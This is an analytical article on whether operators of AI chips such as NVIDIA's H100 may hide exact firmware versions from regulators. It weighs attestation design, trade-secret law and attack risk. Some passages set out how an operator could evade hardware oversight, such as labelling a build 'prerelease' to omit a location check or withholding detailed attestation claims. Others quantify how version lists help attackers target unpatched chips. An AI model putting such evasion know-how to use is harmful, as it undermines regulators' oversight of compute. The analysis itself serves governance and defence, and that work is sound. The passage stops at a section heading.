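# Hiding exact firmware versions of AI chips from regulators: benefits and lost oversight

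## What a chip reports about its firmware, and what can be withheld

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. An AI chip such as NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use to train and run large models, uses it to start its internal engines, manage its memory and limit what the host computer can access. Governments that want to regulate AI through its hardware therefore have an interest in firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working, including checks on a chip's location, counts of the operations it performs, and licences without which the chip slows down or stops. Several of these are of little use if an operator (the company or state that runs the chips) can quietly load firmware that leaves them out.

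A chip can prove to an outside party which firmware it is running, a process engineers call attestation. The proof can disclose the exact version, or only a certified statement that the firmware has some required property, such as having debug access turned off. Withholding the exact version protects the business secrets of chipmakers and operators, and keeps attackers from learning which machines have unpatched flaws. But a regulator may need the version to notice an unusual build, investigate an incident or check the body that issued the certificate.

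Ansari thinks attestation for regulators could build on the H100's existing features, but that it would need more research and development to withstand a state with physical access to the chips. One of the gaps Ansari lists has since closed. The H100's protected mode, which hides data from the machine's host, did not cover several GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes multi-GPU systems on a later NVIDIA generation, where a remote party checks the host processor's report together with the GPU's.

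### From code to a signed report

A build is one compiled release of firmware, and any change to the code makes a new build. In its protected mode, the H100 runs only builds that carry a trusted signature. Each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next stage before running it. NVIDIA has published little about this sequence, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced it together from driver code, patents, forum posts and intercepted traffic in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

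A signature shows who released a build, but not which of many signed builds a chip has loaded. To identify the build, the chip measures the code by computing a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if even one instruction changes. The maker works out in advance the number a genuine, unaltered build should produce, called the reference value. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the company generates and signs these values with every build of its driver and its VBIOS. The VBIOS is the GPU's own firmware. The driver is software on the host computer, but part of the GPU's firmware comes bundled with it.

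On the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, attestation then runs roughly like this:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. At start-up the chip mixes a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which signs its reports.
2. The verifier (the party that will check the measurements) collects the chip's certificates, follows them back to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of them has lost its validity.
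3. The chip produces a signed report. It has 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware version.
4. The verifier reads the versions from that block, fetches the matching reference files from NVIDIA, and compares record by record. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

In the last step, the verifier can't check anything without the version, because the reference files are identified by version. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the example of a request for NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, a file whose name ends with the driver release. If no file matches the version, the lookup fails, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users not to run that version if the problem persists.

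### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet protocols. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) describe three main roles. The attester, here the chip, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values and issues a result. The relying party, usually the regulator in what follows, acts on the result.

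Birkholz and colleagues allow the result to range from a bare yes or no to a long list of claims about the device. The verifier may require a measurement to equal a reference value, fall within a range, or belong to a set.

The evidence can also reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport" model, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and presents that result to the regulator, which never holds the measurements. In the "background check" model, the regulator receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, so it holds the measurements but cannot read them if the chip has encrypted them for the verifier.

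One organisation may fill several roles. NVIDIA, for example, makes the chips, publishes the reference values and runs a remote verification service. A regulator could run its own verifier, and would then have the exact firmware version from the start.

### Certifying a property instead of naming a build

The idea of withholding the version dates back to at least 2004, when Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, objected to how personal computers were about to attest their software through a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. A company selling films or documents could require a particular operating system and shut out Linux. Anyone who received an attestation would get a full description of the machine, which could help them attack it. Every patch also changed the software's hashes, which locked users out of data tied to the old ones.

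Their answer was that the party asking (they call it the challenger) rarely cares about the configuration as such. It cares whether the machine has some property, meaning an aspect of its behaviour that bears on a requirement, and many different configurations can share a property. Ideally the hardware would work out its own properties. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that this is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, so they brought in a trusted third party, in present terms a certifier. The certifier examines a configuration S₀ ahead of time and signs a statement that S₀ provides property P. This is the property certificate. When a challenger later asks for P and sends a fresh random number r, the security chip checks that

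- the certificate bears a valid signature from a certifier the challenger trusts,
- the property named in it is P, and
- the configuration named in it is the one the chip has actually measured.

If all of this holds, the chip signs P together with r and sends the result back. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer, and the challenger never receives S₀.

This version needs a new function in the security chip. For hardware that lacks it, they sketched a variant that uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The machine proves that it holds a chip-signed measurement and a certificate for the same configuration, without showing either. In another variant, the certifier lists all configurations with property P, and the machine proves that its configuration is on the list without revealing which one it is.

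Both sides have to trust the certifier to certify only configurations that really have the property. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted its misbehaviour to be detectable, but this is in tension with their aim of hiding the configuration. Certificates can also become outdated. If a bug turns up in S₀, someone has to withdraw the certificate, and challengers have to learn of the withdrawal. Short validity periods would help, but Sadeghi and Stüble found them an unsatisfying solution.

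Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM reached a similar design in the same year. In *Property Attestation* (2004), they put a "verification proxy" between the two sides, which receives the exact measurements and passes on only the properties. They acknowledged that an enterprise managing its own network, with machines in only a few configurations, doesn't need this because it can easily check exact measurements. An AI data centre, with thousands of near-identical chips on a handful of builds, is much more like that network than like the open world of home computers. So one of the main arguments of 2004, that no verifier could keep up with the number of possible configurations, has little force for AI chips. The argument from secrecy still applies, because a regulator inspects someone else's machines, while the enterprise in the IBM example inspects its own.

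### NVIDIA's claims with the version strings struck out

NVIDIA's service does not issue property certificates in this sense, but its output comes close enough to try the idea on. After checking a GPU, the verifier puts out a set of named claims. These are the ones that matter most in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

| Claim | What it holds | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | a string such as 550.90.07 | exact version |
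| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | a string such as 96.00.9F.00.01 | exact version |
| secboot | whether secure boot is on | property-like |
| dbgstat | whether debug facilities are on | property-like |
| measres | whether the measurements match the reference values | property-like |
| hwmodel, ueid | hardware model and unique identifier | identity of the chip |
| certificate-chain claims | expiry date, status, reason for any revocation | validity of the signatures |

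If only the two version strings were withheld, a regulator could still conclude that a genuine NVIDIA GPU of a known model answered a fresh challenge, with secure boot on and debugging off. The regulator would also know that the verifier found reference files for the driver and the VBIOS, that the signatures on those files were valid, and that the chip's measurements matched them. This may well be enough for a rule that only prohibits debug access.

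The regulator could no longer tell which release the chip runs, how old it is, whether it has a known flaw, or whether another chip runs the same one. The claim that the measurements match does not supply this information, because the verifier compares them with the reference files for whatever version the chip reported. A chip on a two-year-old release and a chip on last week's would both return "success", provided NVIDIA still supplied and vouched for both sets of files. A match shows that the firmware is what NVIDIA released. NVIDIA describes attestation more broadly, as confirmation that a system is authentic, unmodified and operating as intended, but its reference values record what NVIDIA built, not what a regulator requires. Someone has to examine the build to find out whether a given release also enforces a location check or a licence.

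Hiding the version also makes a failed match harder to interpret. NVIDIA has warned that some GPUs of the H100's generation can harmlessly fail attestation after a repair procedure that permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which changes what the chip measures. The warning covers driver versions r550.0 to r550.90.12. If a regulator saw only "fail" and not the version string, it couldn't check whether the chip fell in that range, and would have to ask the operator or treat a repaired chip as suspect.

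Removing the two version strings may also hide less than it seems to, because the claims still include the expiry dates of the certificates behind the reference files. If NVIDIA signed successive releases under certificates with different dates, the regulator could use those dates to group chips much as it could with the version strings, and could use the unique identifier to see when an update moved a chip to another group. NVIDIA's older version 2.0 format reveals less here, with a single true-or-false claim that the certificates are valid. In both formats, the overall pass or fail is in an outer set of claims, which contains only a digest of the detailed set. An operator could in principle hand over the outer set and withhold the detailed one.

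### Five levels of disclosure

There are useful options between full disclosure and reporting only a pass. The Internet-Draft *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, June 2026) gives as examples a proof that a firmware version is at least some required version, and a proof that a component belongs to an approved set. Neither proof reveals the exact version or component.

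To illustrate the differences, this section and later ones use a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, all of which pass attestation. Of these, 6,000 run firmware build A, 2,500 run B, 1,450 run C, 45 run D and 5 run E.

| Level of disclosure | What the regulator gets for each chip | What it can see of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | the hash of the loaded firmware | five different hashes, on 6,000, 2,500, 1,450, 45 and 5 chips |
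| Version string | the release label | the same split, unless two builds carry the same label |
| "At least version v" | proof that the release is v or later | 10,000 chips at v or later, if v is the oldest of the five |
| "One of an approved set" | proof that the build is on a list | 10,000 chips on the list, if it includes all five |
| "Baseline satisfied" | the verifier's word that the chip meets a policy | 10,000 passes |

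NVIDIA's version 3.0 claims contain no hashes, so even a regulator who reads them in full learns only the firmware's version string. The regulator loses far more information if chips report only "at least version v" or something less specific. It then can't see how many chips run each version, or distinguish the five chips on build E from the other 9,995.

How much each level hides depends on who chooses the questions. If the regulator can choose v and ask as often as it likes, it can find the exact version by asking whether the chip runs "at least version v". With sixteen possible releases, four such questions are enough. An approved set with only one member also reveals the exact version. Similarly, Sadeghi and Stüble wanted the certifier's list kept secret because a challenger who could read it might refuse any property whose list included a build it disliked. A scheme that relies on these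 levels has to fix the threshold or the set in advance, or at least limit the number of questions.

Another weakness of "at least version v" is that it treats newer firmware as safer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology that AMD's server processors use to shield virtual machines from their host, describes two fields in the latest report format. One records which fixes for known vulnerabilities were active when the virtual machine started, and the other records which are active when the chip makes the report. A verifier can use these fields to distinguish a machine that has a fix applied from one that merely has newer firmware. The fields are close to properties in Sadeghi and Stüble's sense, except that the hardware reports them directly, without a certifier.

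The meaning of "baseline satisfied" depends on the policy that defines the baseline. That meaning is fixed if the regulator wrote the policy or at least receives an identifier for it. If the verifier can rewrite the policy on its own, "baseline satisfied" may refer to a laxer test in June than it did in March.

### Who still sees the version

Even when the exact firmware version is hidden from the regulator, some verifier must compare the exact measurements with the reference values before anyone can truthfully report "baseline satisfied". Ounsworth and colleagues therefore distinguish between disclosure to the verifier, to the relying party, and to eavesdroppers. Encryption protects against eavesdroppers, and coarse results limit what the relying party learns. A scheme can restrict and audit disclosure to the verifier and make it explicit but, in their view, cannot generally remove it.

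In NVIDIA's system, for example, NVIDIA reads the versions if its remote service does the checking. If the operator runs the verification software locally, the software still requests reference files from NVIDIA by version, from a catalogue of releases that IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes as public. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA also collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. The operator knows what it has installed in either case. So when a chipmaker or an operator asks to keep versions from a regulator, it is asking to withhold information that at least one party, and often two, already has. That may be reasonable, but it is a smaller request than total secrecy, and it leaves room for an arrangement in which a certifier or a technical agency holds the exact versions and the regulator can ask for them on stated terms.

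The zero-knowledge designs of 2004 are the best counterexample, because no outside party sees the measurement during the check. The certifier knows which builds it has approved but does not learn which machines run them, and only the machine's own software handles the exact value. This could let an operator hide its versions much more thoroughly, but a regulator would then have no independent party to ask about a particular chip. NVIDIA's current verifier looks up reference files by version, so it does not work this way. Ounsworth and colleagues favour such proofs for sensitive claims but say the proofs do not replace the verifier's own appraisal of the evidence.

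A draft by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann is the most direct recent argument for giving relying parties less information. It recommends that a verifier disclose only what the recipient needs. A party interested only in an enterprise baseline would get "baseline satisfied" and an indication that the result is fresh, but no list of component versions. The draft is a first version written by three individuals, not a standard, and it expires on 20 December 2026. In their July 2026 slides, *RATS Privacy Framework*, they describe it as rough and meant to start discussion.

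It also concerns other recipients. The slides describe a hypothetical web service that asks a phone for its model and then turns the user away because the manufacturer has not paid a fee. A regulator with legal powers over a data centre is a different sort of recipient, and the draft leaves room for it. The draft lets a relying party have the details if its own decision requires them and the device's owner authorises it, and says that policies that depend on vendor and version can be appropriate inside a boundary such as a managed data centre. Birkholz and colleagues have the opposite emphasis, remarking that in many cases the whole point of attestation is to provide reliable information about a device's type and firmware. Neither document specifies what a regulator's decision requires, which depends on the regulator's job. An agency that only has to decide whether a chip may stay switched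 on can do without much of the information it would need to find five chips running build E among 10,000.

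## Protecting the business secrets of chipmakers and operators

A chipmaker that wants to keep exact versions from a regulator can build its case on four premises:

1. Firmware embodies valuable secrets.
2. An exact version reveals some of them.
3. A regulator that held exact versions would leak or misuse them.
4. Confidentiality law does not protect the company well enough against that.

If all four conditions hold, the regulator should accept property certificates instead of exact firmware versions, but the argument fails if any one of them does not. Operators have a separate interest in hiding which machines run which builds, and for chips already on the market, their case for secrecy is stronger than the chipmakers'.

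Firmware contains business secrets. NVIDIA had published so little about how the H100 starts up that Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the process. NVIDIA also describes some of the data structures that a GPU measures for attestation as proprietary. But much of the compiled firmware reaches customers on the chip or with the driver, so a competitor can buy a GPU and study it. The secrets that remain after a sale are mostly in the source code and design documents.

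### What an exact version reveals about the code

The second premise is much harder to defend. Each measurement in NVIDIA's GPU reference files is a SHA-384 hash, which is 48 bytes long regardless of the size of the code, and the code can't practically be recovered from it. Someone who already has a copy of a build can hash it and compare the results to confirm a guess about what a chip is running. The labels add little, since entries in the sample file in NVIDIA's guide have names like Measurement_0 and Measurement_1, which don't indicate what each one covers.

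Hashes hide a setting less well than they hide code if the setting has only a few possible values, because a reader can hash each value until one matches. Some settings aren't hashed at all. A walk-through on the IETF wiki describes the reference file for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card, which has five measurements. One is a raw value, 00000001, whose meaning NVIDIA does not document for that card. A chipmaker could reasonably worry about exposing settings this way, although NVIDIA itself published this one.

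In April 2025, anyone could send a single request, without logging in, to the NVIDIA service that supplies verifiers with reference values and get back a list of identifiers for GPU drivers, VBIOS builds, network cards and switches. The entry for the ConnectX-7 contained the product, part number, firmware version and date of the last update, 14 March 2025. In its current guide, NVIDIA tells users to send a key from an NVIDIA developer account with each request. This may help NVIDIA see who is asking, but it is unlikely to stop a competitor from getting the list.

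NVIDIA has already disclosed the name and reference values of every release in the catalogue, and often a rough date. A regulator who reads 535.104.05 in an attestation therefore learns only that a particular machine runs that release, which may be the operator's secret but is not NVIDIA's.

Totals may be commercially sensitive for NVIDIA even if single reports are not. A regulator with reports from every operator could see how quickly customers adopt each release and which releases they avoid, which the catalogue doesn't show. If half the world's H100s stayed on last year's driver because the new one slowed down training, that would be useful to a competitor's sales staff. But this information is very different from the secrets in the firmware, and a regulator can protect it by not publishing totals.

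Some cloud customers are pushing for more openness. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes customers who want to audit the software image itself, because one bad update can make a whole fleet unsafe. The group, an industry body that writes standards for security chips, considers two options workable. A vendor can undergo one vetted audit that all its customers rely on, which is close to property certification, or it can publish its compiled builds in an open repository, with a public log that exposes later tampering. A vendor that publishes its builds can no longer object to a regulator learning about them.

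### Builds that are not in any catalogue

The chipmaker's argument is much stronger for unannounced builds. Suppose a cloud company designs an AI chip for its own data centres. It has no outside customers who need reference values, so it has no reason to publish any. In March the regulator receives reports from 40 chips running a build it hasn't seen before, and by June from 4,000. Anyone who sees these reports can infer that something has moved from the laboratory into production, and roughly how fast. They can infer this from a hash without a version string, because a new hash means a new build. The number of new hashes each month also shows how often the engineers revise their firmware.

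Measurements can reveal more if the new build is a variant of a published one. If 60 of the 64 records in an H100's report matched a public release and four did not, a reader would know that the changes were confined to a few components. If the chipmaker made the build for a single customer, even the variant's existence may be sensitive, because it shows that the customer requested and received custom firmware. A competitor bidding for the same customer could use that information.

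Hiding the version protects these secrets only partly. A report in NVIDIA's format would reveal a new chip even with the version removed, because the hardware model would still be listed. A company that wants to hide an unreleased product needs the regulator to withhold the hardware model as well, or to keep the whole report confidential.

These secrets also expire, often when the product launches. A regulator could therefore accept a property certificate for a prerelease build and collect the exact version some months later. Exempting prerelease builds altogether would be riskier, because an operator could label a build "prerelease" and leave out the location check.

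When an operator uses NVIDIA GPUs, NVIDIA may already see the firmware versions, so disclosure to a regulator adds only one more outside party. With in-house chips, the same company designs the chip, writes the firmware and runs the data centre, so the regulator may be the first outsider to see a version. That company loses more by disclosing versions, but the regulator also has more reason to ask for them, because no other outsider can confirm what the company reports.

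### What the mix of builds reveals about an operator

An operator's secret is the pattern of builds across its machines. One way to measure what a single report adds to that pattern is surprisal. If a fraction p of the chips run a certain build, then learning that a chip runs it carries −log₂(p) bits of information. Each bit halves the number of chips the report could have come from. In the example fleet of 10,000 chips, the values are:

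| Report | Share of fleet (p) | Surprisal in bits | Chips it could have come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| build A | 0.6 | 0.74 | 6,000 |
| build B | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2,500 |
| build C | 0.145 | 2.79 | 1,450 |
| build D | 0.0045 | 7.80 | 45 |
| build E | 0.0005 | 10.97 | 5 |
| "all pass" | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |

Singling out one chip in this fleet takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, bits of information. A report that a chip runs build E supplies about 11 of them. The average over all chips is only 1.4 bits, because most chips run a common build. If the operator replaced every version with "all pass", it would withhold very little information about a typical chip but nearly all the information about the 50 chips on builds D and E.

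If the report includes the chip's unique identifier, as NVIDIA's does, the regulator already knows which chip it is, and the surprisal only measures how unusual the chip's firmware is. Surprisal also depends on the comparison group. If the regulator oversees 100,000 chips and 20,000 of them run build E, a report of E carries 2.3 bits, and the five chips in this data centre look less like an experiment and more like machines moved from another site. Surprisal does not measure commercial harm either, because a rare build may be an unimportant leftover, while a common one may show which product the operator is counting on.

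The harm comes from what an outsider can work out about the business:

- The hardware in a cluster. NVIDIA's identifiers contain the GPU's product code or the network card's part number, so a full list of a data centre's firmware is also a partial inventory. Hiding versions would not hide the number of GPUs, or their model if the report still includes it.
- How the operator patches. If 6,000 chips move to build A within two days of its release while 1,450 stay on C for four months, a reader learns how the operator schedules maintenance and which machines it is reluctant to interrupt. Attackers could use the same list to find machines with known flaws.
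- Who its customers are. Suppose one customer rents the 1,450 chips on build C and insists on that build because it has tested its software there. If all of them switch to A on the same day, a competitor might guess both the size of the contract and the date it ended.

Removing the operator's name from returns would not help much, because a fleet split 60%, 25%, 14.5%, 0.45% and 0.05% across five builds is probably recognisable from one month to the next.

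For released builds, the operator has a better argument than the chipmaker, because the version reveals information that the operator has not published. But much of that information appears only in records for many chips over many months, so a regulator could reduce the exposure by deleting old records and still see the version at each check.

### What a regulator might do with exact versions

A regulator can't leak information it never collects. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, decided to collect less in a rule on internet-connected cars. The rule restricts certain hardware and software with ties to China or Russia. BIS first proposed that companies submit an inventory of their software components, including a version string and a hash for each. After industry comments, its final rule of January 2025 dropped both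 items from the minimum documentation and no longer required companies to submit the inventory. Companies instead certify their compliance once a year, or when something material changes. They must also keep records for ten years, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Finalizes Connected Vehicle Prohibitions* (2025).

This is a weak precedent for property certificates. BIS's reasons were mainly about burden. Commenters had argued that automated scanning tools might not supply all the detail, and that manufacturers had too little time to gather it. AI chips that support attestation produce their measurements automatically, so this objection is much weaker for them. The car rule also has a different purpose, which is to identify who designed or supplied the software, and a supplier's name helps more with that than a hash does. One commenter told BIS that the fuller inventory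 would let it look up known vulnerabilities and check the integrity of code. BIS declined to act on the suggestion, but a firmware regulator may be responsible for both tasks.

A regulator might also misuse version information to favour some vendors. Sadeghi and Stüble made non-discrimination a requirement of their scheme, so that challengers, the parties checking a machine, could neither favour selected configurations nor learn which one it had. They worried that a film company might deliberately shut out Linux, and also that a challenger unable to assess every configuration would accept only a few mainstream ones, which would hurt smaller vendors.

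Chen, Löhr and colleagues, in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, shared the worry about vendors and designed a protocol that needs no certifier. The two sides agree beforehand on a list of acceptable configurations. The machine then proves that its configuration is on the list with a ring signature, which shows that some member of a group signed without showing which. The regulator would know the whole list and could still refuse to include a vendor's builds, but the operator would see this happen because it also has to agree to the list.

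The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the architecture of internet standards, raised a similar concern about a proposal to check web browsers by attestation. IAB (2023) argued that open services should not require specific software, because this locks users into a few products and obstructs security research. A service could instead check a property, such as whether a human is involved. The board made an exception for services that intentionally restrict access, where it considers attestation a valuable security measure. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, replied that the harm comes from particular policies, not from attestation itself. Its list of good uses begins with detecting unpatched software.

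The IAB's objection to naming software doesn't apply to a licensed AI data centre, which is not an open service like email, but the fear of favouritism still applies, at least in part. A reasonable test is whether the difference between two builds matters to the rule the regulator enforces. The regulator should refuse a build that lacks a legally required location check or that its maker has withdrawn. Refusing a small vendor's build only because the agency hasn't examined it yet is the kind of discrimination Sadeghi and Stüble described. Property certificates don't prevent this, since a certifier with too few staff would also examine the big vendors' builds first.

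Some rules, like the car rule, depend on who the vendor is, and chips from a rival state's company would raise the same issue. A regulator enforcing such a rule needs to know who supplied the firmware, but it can learn that without the exact version. The car rule also lets companies ask BIS for an advisory opinion and appeal if BIS refuses to authorise a transaction. A right of appeal probably protects a small vendor better than hiding versions would, because the regulator can still refuse a build for a good reason.

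A machine can also hide its configuration in routine checks but keep it available for disputes. Sadeghi and Stüble describe an earlier proposal in which the machine sends its configuration encrypted, so that the service provider can't read it but a court can have it decrypted. They objected that the provider could not check anything when the machine connected. Sending a property certificate alongside the encrypted configuration would let the provider check the certified properties at that point.

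### The protection US law already gives

US officials who receive business secrets already have a duty to keep them. Under the *Trade Secrets Act*, a federal officer or employee who discloses such information without legal authority faces a fine or up to a year in prison, and loses the job. The Act covers information about a company's "operations, style of work, or apparatus" as well as its trade secrets, and an operator could reasonably argue that this includes the mix of firmware builds in a data centre.

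A company may worry less about a rogue official than about a competitor filing a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. Exemption 4 of the act covers confidential commercial information. For information that companies had to submit, courts used to ask whether release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in a case over grocery shops' receipts from food stamps. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, agencies now consider whether the company customarily keeps the information private and whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

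This standard fits firmware versions fairly well. NVIDIA could not plausibly claim that the contents of its public catalogue are confidential. An operator's record of which machines run which build would probably qualify if the operator keeps it from outsiders. Sharing that record with NVIDIA's verification service should not change this, since information can remain confidential after its owner shares it with a few others. But the data loses its protection if the agency announces in advance that it will publish it. A firmware rule should therefore include an express promise of confidentiality.

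Export control law goes further. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the government must withhold from the public what it obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements and investigations, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest. The company does not have to show that it customarily keeps the information private. But congressional committees can request the information, the Government Accountability Office can obtain it, and Commerce can share it with other agencies. A committee can also publish a confidential submission if the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. The same section lets Commerce demand records, so a company that files only property certificates may still have to produce exact firmware versions later.

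It is hard to tell how well the criminal penalty works. A page on *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, the U.S. Code section that contains the Trade Secrets Act, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026, counted before the year ended. That may mean officials rarely leak, or that prosecutors rarely bring charges. A penalty for officials also would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency's database. The fourth premise is therefore partly true even domestically, and it is most serious for unannounced builds, where a single leak can reveal a product plan.

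### When the regulator is foreign

Most of this protection does not extend abroad. To convict someone under the Trade Secrets Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The Act would not cover a foreign inspector who passed an American company's firmware versions to a local competitor.

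The US government can also pass companies' secrets abroad. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies report on their chemical plants, and Congress exempted their confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests. But the U.S. Code's *22 USC 6744* makes an exception for the Technical Secretariat, the convention's international inspection body. The U.S. Code's *§ 6744. Confidentiality of information* also lists exceptions for Congress and for enforcement. The government normally has to give notice before an agency discloses exempt information in the national interest. For a separate national-security programme, the U.S. Code's *50 USC 4588* (2025) permits sharing with allied governments, subject to confidentiality requirements. In both cases, the company then depends on the recipient to keep its secrets.

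Governments can promise each other to respect business secrets, as the United States and China did in their "Phase One" trade deal of 2020. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Phase 1 of the trade deal* (2020) quotes the deal's definition of confidential business information, which includes operations, customer information and inventories if disclosure is likely to cause substantial competitive harm. This definition could well cover an operator's mix of firmware builds. According to the US Trade Representative's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet*, China also agreed not to force American companies to disclose "unnecessary" technical information. But a Chinese regulator could argue that exact versions are necessary to check American chips for hidden functions, and an American regulator could argue the same about Chinese chips.

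## Keeping unpatched vulnerabilities from attackers

An operator that trusts the law to protect its business secrets may still object to a regulator holding its firmware versions, because the records could help someone attack its chips. Chipmakers usually announce security flaws by version, so anyone who knows which version a chip runs can look up the flaws it still has. Sadeghi and Stüble raised this concern in 2004. Ounsworth and colleagues point out that a report made after an attack can also show the attacker that it worked, for example through a higher boot count.

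The argument for withholding versions from a regulator also assumes that the regulator's records would gather many operators' versions in one place, that an attacker could obtain them, and that the attacker could then choose targets much better than before. The first assumption is correct, but NVIDIA may already have a similar collection if many operators use its verification service, so the regulator's copy might only be a second target for thieves. The other two assumptions depend on who the attacker is and which version has the flaw.

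### Three adversaries

An eavesdropper intercepts reports on their way to the regulator. Ordinary encryption prevents this, so eavesdroppers alone are a poor reason to withhold versions.

An attacker who broke into the regulator's systems could copy every operator's records at once. This has come close to happening in the chemical industry. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, warned chemical companies that an intruder had been inside its Chemical Security Assessment Tool from 23 to 26 January of that year. The tool held site security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical facilities. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but it could not rule out unauthorised access. According to SecurityWeek, the intruder exploited a flaw in Ivanti remote-access equipment days after CISA had released an alert about it. A firmware regulator should plan for a break-in,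 since even the agency that issues such alerts had one.

The intelligence service of the regulator's own country may be able to request the firmware records through official channels, without breaking in. Encryption won't stop it if the regulator has the keys. This should most worry foreign operators and domestic operators that have foreign governments as customers.

### What a list of versions adds to an attack

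In the example fleet of 10,000 chips, suppose a flaw affects only one build. An attacker who has the list of versions always picks a vulnerable chip. An attacker without the list picks chips at random, with these results:

| Build with the flaw | Chance that one random pick is vulnerable | Chance of at least one vulnerable chip in ten picks | How many times better the list does on the first pick |
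|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | over 99% | 1.7 |
| B | 25% | 94% | 4 |
| C | 14.5% | 79% | 6.9 |
| D | 0.45% | 4.4% | 222 |
| E | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2,000 |

If the flaw is in build A, hiding the versions achieves little, because an attacker who picks a chip at random already finds a vulnerable one 60% of the time. If it is in build C, a random pick succeeds only 14.5% of the time, so the list would help the attacker much more. The list would help even more for builds D and E, but only 50 chips run them, and an attacker may not care about those chips unless they do something special. Build C is probably the most worrying case, since it is common enough to be worth attacking but rare enough that most guesses fail.

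The consequences of a failed attempt matter as much as the odds of success. An attacker who can try ten chips unnoticed will probably find build C anyway. But if the first failure alerts the operator's security team, the difference between a 14.5% chance and certainty may determine whether the attack is worth trying.

The list is more valuable to an attacker when it covers many operators. Suppose the regulator oversees 20 data centres of this size and only one still has chips on build C. A chip picked at random from all 200,000 then has a 0.7% chance of running it, so the list improves the attacker's odds about 138-fold. A thief would learn nothing about the other 19 from a leak at a single operator.

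Concealment barely helps in some situations. A customer who rents an H100 in the cloud can request its attestation and read the versions. An attacker could therefore keep renting until they got a chip with a vulnerable build, even if the regulator never learned the versions. Concealment also doesn't help when every build has the flaw, because attackers then don't need versions to choose targets. It is most useful for closed data centres that outsiders can't rent from, when a known flaw affects a minority of chips and failed attempts are risky.

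### The debate over software bills of materials

Critics of secrecy can object that hiding a chip's firmware version doesn't fix its vulnerabilities, and that an operator may take longer to patch them if it feels safe because nobody knows which versions it runs.

Security experts have had a similar argument about software bills of materials (SBOMs), machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software. *Response to Software Bill of Materials Elements*, by Hoole and Angelo of the software company Micro Focus, raised the concern that these lists could help attackers scout targets and prepare attacks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked for comments, and a group it convened addressed the concern in *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021). The group conceded that attackers can use SBOMs but argued that they don't need them. WannaCry, a malicious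 program that spread indiscriminately, did its damage without any list of targets. Attackers also have tools that identify components easily, while defenders often find the same task difficult or even unlawful. With an SBOM, a company under attack can learn whether it is affected within minutes or hours, instead of the days or weeks it might otherwise take. Chris Hughes, a security adviser quoted in ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'*, saw some truth in the argument that SBOMs give attackers a roadmap, but thought attackers were already succeeding without them.

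This defence of openness only partly applies to firmware records. An SBOM lists what is in a product and is the same for every customer. A regulator's records would show which machines run which release, which an attacker can't learn by buying and taking apart a copy of the product. The benefit to defenders is also smaller, because operators already know their own versions, and a regulator that learns of a flaw in one release can warn every operator without knowing which of them run it. NTIA's point that an SBOM need not be public does support the regulator's case, since confidential records are much less exposed than published ones.

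The best reply to the objection that hiding versions is weak security is that delaying attackers helps while operators install a patch. Suppose the operator updates the 1,450 chips on build C at an even pace over 30 days. The total exposure is 1,450 × 30 / 2 = 21,750 chip-days, counting each day a chip spends unpatched. If hiding the versions delays a targeted attacker for the first 10 days, about 967 chips are still unpatched when the delay ends, and their remaining exposure is 967 × 20 / 2, or roughly 9,670 chip-days. A delay lasting one third of the rollout therefore removes more than half of the exposure.

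That calculation assumes that the attacker is ready on the first day and has no other way to find the chips. It also assumes that the operator finishes the rollout. If a customer insists on keeping build C, hiding the version only postpones the attack.

### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

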